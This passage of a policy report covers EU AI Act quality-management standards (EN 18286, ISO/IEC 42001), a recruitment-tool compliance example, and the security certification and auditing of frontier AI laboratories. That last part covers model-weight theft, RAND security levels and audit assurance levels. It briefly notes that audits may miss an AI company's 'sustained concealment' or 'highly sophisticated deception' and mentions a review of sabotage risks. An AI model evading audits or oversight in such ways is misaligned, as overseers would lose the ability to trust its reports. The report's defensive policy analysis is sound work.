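The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. Work on the QMS standard was formally approved only in October 2024, five months after the AI Office's reported view of ISO/IEC 42001. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and then an extended one that August.

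The draft went out for comment a year later. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a service that tracks technology regulation. On 24 July, BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced the standard's publication. The Official Journal carried the postponement the same day.

The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the Act, and the others were still in development that October.

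Compared with ISO/IEC 42001, the new standard adds the duties that come with selling a regulated product. CMS highlights post-market monitoring, serious incident reporting and technical documentation. The draft also included the Act's reporting deadlines. A provider must report a serious incident immediately, and no later than 2 days if it disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone has died and 15 days otherwise. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

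Two annexes compare the clauses of EN 18286 with those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. They help a company find the procedures it can reuse. A match means that two clauses deal with the same subject, but meeting one does not necessarily satisfy the other.

Annex ZA limits the legal benefit of following EN 18286. In the draft, it linked the standard's clauses to the thirteen items of Article 17(1). The Act's requirements for the AI system itself, such as data governance, human oversight and accuracy, are in other articles and will have their own standards. A supplier of hiring software can therefore follow EN 18286 fully without its software being presumed to meet the Act's accuracy requirement.

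The wording of Article 40 also leaves a small doubt about whether the presumption can cover Article 17. As adopted in 2024, Article 40 grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 17 is in Section 3. Smith wrote that the standard would "hopefully" confer the presumption for Article 17. Since the Commission requested a standard for that article and then cited the standard, a national authority seems unlikely to contest the presumption on this ground.

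In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters because the committees developing these standards write documents with legal consequences, a power that the committee behind ISO/IEC 42001 does not have in the EU.

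### A certified recruitment tool

Take the company that sells software for ranking job applicants, and suppose that it now holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its product is high-risk, so Article 17 will apply from 2 December 2027, and it may assess itself. Its existing AIMS gives it roughly this starting point:

| Coverage | Article 17 items | Work left |
|---|---|---|
| Largely covered | Record-keeping (k), resources (l), accountability (m) | Check that the scope includes everyone who works on the product |
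| Partly covered | Design (b), development quality (c), testing (d), data (f), risk management (g), communication (j) | Tie each one to the Act and to this product |
| Missing in the form required | Compliance strategy (a), technical standards (e), post-market monitoring (h), incident reporting (i) | Build the procedures |

In the first group, the company already has named managers, trained staff and controlled documents. But if the certificate's scope leaves out the team that adapts the ranking model for each client, the company must bring that team into its quality management system.

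The second group takes more work. The company has a testing procedure, for example, but it chose the tests to suit its own objectives. Under the draft of EN 18286, it would turn each legal requirement into something it can check. For human oversight, it might require that a recruiter can see why the software ranked an applicant low and can overrule the ranking. The company would test this before release and after modifications, even minor ones.

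EN 18286 would not specify how large a gap in error rates between men and women is acceptable, and the European standard on bias was still in development in October 2026.

Risk management needs a similar revision, because the Act is concerned with harm to applicants and not with the loss of a big client.

The gaps in the third group are the most serious. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on monitoring AI systems in operation and on telling users about incidents, but post-market monitoring under the Act requires more. The company must actively collect information from the employers that use its software and decide in advance which results will trigger a correction.

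Suppose a client discovers that an update ranks women lower for engineering jobs, in breach of equality law. Serious incidents under the Act include breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so the company may have no more than 15 days to report to the authorities. If its AIMS sends such complaints to a quarterly management review, the company could follow its certified procedure exactly and still miss the deadline.

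Vendors and consultants sometimes express the overlap between ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 as a single percentage, but any such figure depends on judgment. In the table, ISO/IEC 42001 largely covers three of the thirteen items, or 23%. Counting each partly covered item as half raises the overlap to 46%, and counting each in full raises it to 69%. Another assessor could reasonably classify several items differently. The provider has to meet all thirteen items regardless of the overlap.

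There is nonetheless a good case for ISO/IEC 42001 as groundwork. CMS expects that most organisations with a management system can adapt it rather than rebuild it. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) recommends that holders of ISO/IEC 42001 use the comparison table to connect their AIMS to the Act. BSI sells both standards, so it has an interest in customers buying both, but the advice is sensible. A company can write a compliance strategy in a few weeks. Getting engineers to record their tests and managers to read the results takes much longer, and a company that earned its certificate honestly has already done that.

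### Colorado's shortcut

Colorado took a different approach and named ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2024 AI law. The law required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in important decisions, including hiring. A company accused of a violation had a defence if it had both found and corrected the problem through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with ISO/IEC 42001, the US government's AI risk management framework or an equivalent.

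Colorado gave legal weight to an existing international standard, while the EU had a new one written to fit its law. To use Colorado's defence, a company needed good management and also had to find and fix the fault. The defence is unreliable, however, because Colorado postponed the law from February to June 2026, and in 2026 its legislators considered a narrower replacement without the risk management duties that had given ISO/IEC 42001 its place in the original.

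## Could certification secure frontier AI laboratories?

Frontier AI laboratories' current certificates do not show that the laboratories could withstand their most capable attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic both have ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but the companies' public descriptions of these certificates mostly name customer products. Security researchers worry more about a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that contain its abilities. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

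### What the laboratories' certificates cover

Of the two companies, OpenAI publishes more detail. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the ISMS behind ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. A longer list in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows that six products, including the API and the coding assistant Codex, fell under all three of ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27701 and SOC 2 in July 2026. The list omits personal ChatGPT accounts, training clusters and the models that OpenAI's staff use internally.

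OpenAI describes its AIMS more broadly, as covering its "consumer and business AI products and models". The word "models" could include model development, but OpenAI does not specify whether the AIMS covers the storage of weights or internal use.

Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 in a help article about its commercial products, without giving their scopes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) lists the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, also without a scope. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, a reseller's document for public bodies in Texas, places Claude for Enterprise in a production environment assessed for SOC 2. Production environments serve finished models to customers, so this provides no information about training.

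Amazon and Microsoft certify by product too. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for four named services. The first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings.

A server that answers customers' questions needs a copy of the weights, so the certified controls may well protect that copy. It is unclear from the public documents whether they also protect the copies in training clusters, backups and research systems. Customers can find out more, since Anthropic supplies its compliance documents on request and OpenAI lets authenticated users read its latest SOC 2 report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026. The general public, which a theft would also harm, can see only the product lists.

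Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call the underlying problem a "boundary mismatch". A company can protect its API with logins, usage limits and monitoring while leaving its weight storage or training systems exposed. A thief can then bypass the API's protections by attacking the exposed systems directly. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already lost research secrets to theft, and they suspect that there are many more cases.

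### Why weights strain the ISO/IEC 27001 approach

Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company decides how much risk to accept and chooses its controls accordingly. This works tolerably well for a customer database, because its loss also hurts the company. When an AI model's weights are stolen, much more of the harm could fall on other people, for example if criminals used the model to attack hospitals' computers.

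Suppose that a laboratory faces a 2% chance each year of having its model weights stolen, and that the theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $50 billion. A new security measure that halved the chance would be worth $10 million a year to the company and $510 million to the world as a whole. If the measure costs $100 million a year, a company whose risk assessment counts only its own losses will reject it, and an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor will have little reason to object.

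*AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes the same argument about the highest levels of security, where each extra layer costs much more than the last and the benefits spread across society. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that general security frameworks increasingly let organisations define their own requirements. They thought this reasonable for a company mainly responsible for its own finances, but a problem when the company's security matters to society.

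A second problem is that the plan-do-check-act loop depends on a company noticing and correcting its failures. The likely attackers include states, which will try to steal weights without leaving a trace, and RAND reports that most intrusions by such advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. A laboratory could therefore run its loop faithfully, record no incidents and conclude that its controls were working.

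Under ISO/IEC 27001, a laboratory could include withstanding a foreign intelligence service in its risk criteria, and the auditor would then hold it to that requirement. But its certificate would look the same as that of a laboratory that had planned only for ordinary criminals.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND proposed security levels based on the type of attacker. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery. They divided attackers into five classes and scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class, counting any score above 1 as feasible. They then assigned each security measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it guards against. The experts adjusted the results over several rounds.

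| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
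| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one way in. For example, a laboratory with excellent software security is still easy to rob if a guard takes bribes.

Many of the measures in SL1 and SL2 are ordinary good practice, and a laboratory with a well-run ISMS probably has most of them, at least within the certificate's scope. From SL3 upwards, the measures become specific to AI and start to slow research. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not show which level its holder has reached.

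However, RAND's levels are not ready to replace the certificate. RAND says its lists of measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it expects security teams to adapt them. The levels are also probabilistic. RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single operation, and a method that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the measures in SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. An auditor who certified a laboratory at SL5 would have to choose between these views.

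### Work on the highest level

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, has since begun working out the requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, though not all contributors necessarily endorse it.

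The draft puts the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each housed in a single building and running only approved code. A physical limit on the outgoing connection caps how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, for example, two terabytes of weights would take about six months to copy, so an attacker who beat every other defence would still have to go unnoticed for that long. The cap also makes it hard to train one model across several sites, a problem that Thiergart and colleagues leave open.

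The SL5 draft starts with the requirements that take years to meet, such as special buildings and hardware, so that laboratories could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its drafters based it on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, because high-security organisations already use it. They are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* argues that a private company cannot reach SL5 alone, since only a government can provide counterintelligence support and some of the physical protection. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first-named author of the 2024 RAND report, proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

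Even perfect protection for weights would not fully protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to them. A researcher can give away some of them in a short conversation, and a cap on outgoing data would not prevent that.

### Security targets in law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses a target similar to RAND's. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers their measures should withstand. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which puts the goal close to SL3. They must also include any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do or soon will. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them adequately,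 and following the code is one way to show that they do.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. A laboratory could cite its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when describing its use of standards, but it would have to describe how it protects the weights separately. SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, although California can fine a company that breaks its own framework.

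Brundage and colleagues compared company policies, the EU code, SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, and found that all of them fully include information security. They add that existing rules contain few substantive standards and generally require only that a company have some policy. An auditor who checks a laboratory against its own policy is in much the same position as an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor.

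### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company: its models, computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit provides.

| Level | Length and access | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
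| AAL-2 | Months; some access to model internals, sample logs, incident records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, any relevant employee | Highly sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

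They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They count the evaluation organisation METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits.

Even at AAL-1, unlike in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities. At AAL-2 they also repeat some of the company's tests to check the reported results. But an AAL-1 audit concentrates on one system and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors, so it reveals little about the security of model weights. An AAL-2 audit can detect basic failures of security controls, so AAL-2 is the lowest level likely to be useful for assessing weight security.

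A laboratory's security level (SL) describes its defences, and the AAL describes the audit that checked them. An AAL-3 audit could therefore establish with high confidence that a laboratory had reached only SL2, and a claim to SL4 based on an AAL-1 audit would deserve little trust.

Brundage and colleagues see a useful precedent in information security certification, which requires organisations to maintain their controls and correct weaknesses as conditions change. They would go further and make an audit's conclusions expire automatically after a major change, such as a new model or weaker safeguards. Microsoft's Copilot certificate, by contrast, remained in force when the default model changed.

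The companies have described a narrower role for outsiders. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, lists three uses for outside assessors: confirming a company's tests, trying different ones, and supplying expertise the company lacks. For example, an outsider might repeat a company's tests if they show a model falling just short of a dangerous ability. The Forum holds that such assessments complement internal work rather than replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes.

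Brundage and colleagues reply that internal safety teams face pressure to approve releases on time, and that auditors should therefore choose their own methods and be able to widen their inquiry. The Forum's report covers dangerous abilities and safeguards but not broader audits of the company, so it offers little help with a poorly guarded training cluster.

### Who would license the auditors?

Certification bodies audit organizations against ISO standards, and accreditation bodies supervise the certification bodies. Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman had issued its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and that the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited Schellman. The board can withdraw accreditation from a certification body that does poor work.

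Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, but with stronger powers, for auditors of frontier AI. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the accounting scandal at Enron. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to government approval, and could inspect audits, impose fines and revoke credentials. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint its board members and would reserve seats for people from outside the AI and auditing industries. They also want alternatives to companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

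Requiring licences for evaluators could also slow audits down. Without licences, small specialist groups could start at once, which matters while so few organisations can audit a frontier laboratory. But a laboratory could then pick the most lenient evaluator, and there would be no licence to revoke if an evaluator was careless. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation take part in audits, but only in limited roles such as technical analysis.

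Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft adapts US rules for buildings that hold classified information, but assigns accreditation to the laboratory's own chief security officer or site security manager. That may be practical for a first draft, but it would not reassure anyone who already distrusts the laboratory.

### Combining the proposals

Certificates, security levels and deep audits could work together. A certificate that covers model weights and training systems would give some assurance about routine tasks, such as cancelling the accounts of people who leave. A law or contract could name the attacker that the laboratory must withstand, and auditors could test whether it can. Naming the attacker matters most, because otherwise certifiers and auditors have to rely on the laboratory's own idea of adequate security. The easiest improvement would be for laboratories to include weights in the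 certificate's scope and publish the full scope statement.

Most of the practical objections are to deep audits, starting with their cost. An AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million, many times the price of a typical ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. This is still a small sum for a frontier laboratory. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, a model from 2023, and a $1 million audit would be little more than 1% of that. The security measures themselves are a more serious burden, since isolated networks and restricted access slow down researchers every day.

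A shortage of auditors is harder to fix. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to promote frontier auditing, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards two years of work by 14 staff, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). It is a think tank and does not aim to audit the industry itself. Brundage expects accounting and testing firms, or new companies, to do that. Brundage and colleagues also propose training academic researchers. They warn that demanding more audits than good auditors can supply would encourage corner-cutting, which is a reason to introduce the higher levels gradually.

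Laboratories also worry about secrecy, with some justification, because an auditor who knows where the weights are and how the company guards them becomes a target for spies. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises, using its devices and dividing sensitive information among team members. They can also test a cap on outgoing data without handling the weights. Technical tools that let auditors test a model without seeing the company's secrets are less mature. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops such software, has tried its tools with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems outside production.

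Rapid change at AI laboratories makes any fixed assessment less reliable, including a three-year certificate. Brundage and colleagues would vary the frequency of checks by subject: a yearly or half-yearly review for governance and security arrangements, a new review after a major release or incident, and automatic monitoring for settings that can change overnight. Periodic audits are enough for buildings and staff vetting, which change slowly. Model weights need closer attention because an employee can make a new copy the week after an audit.
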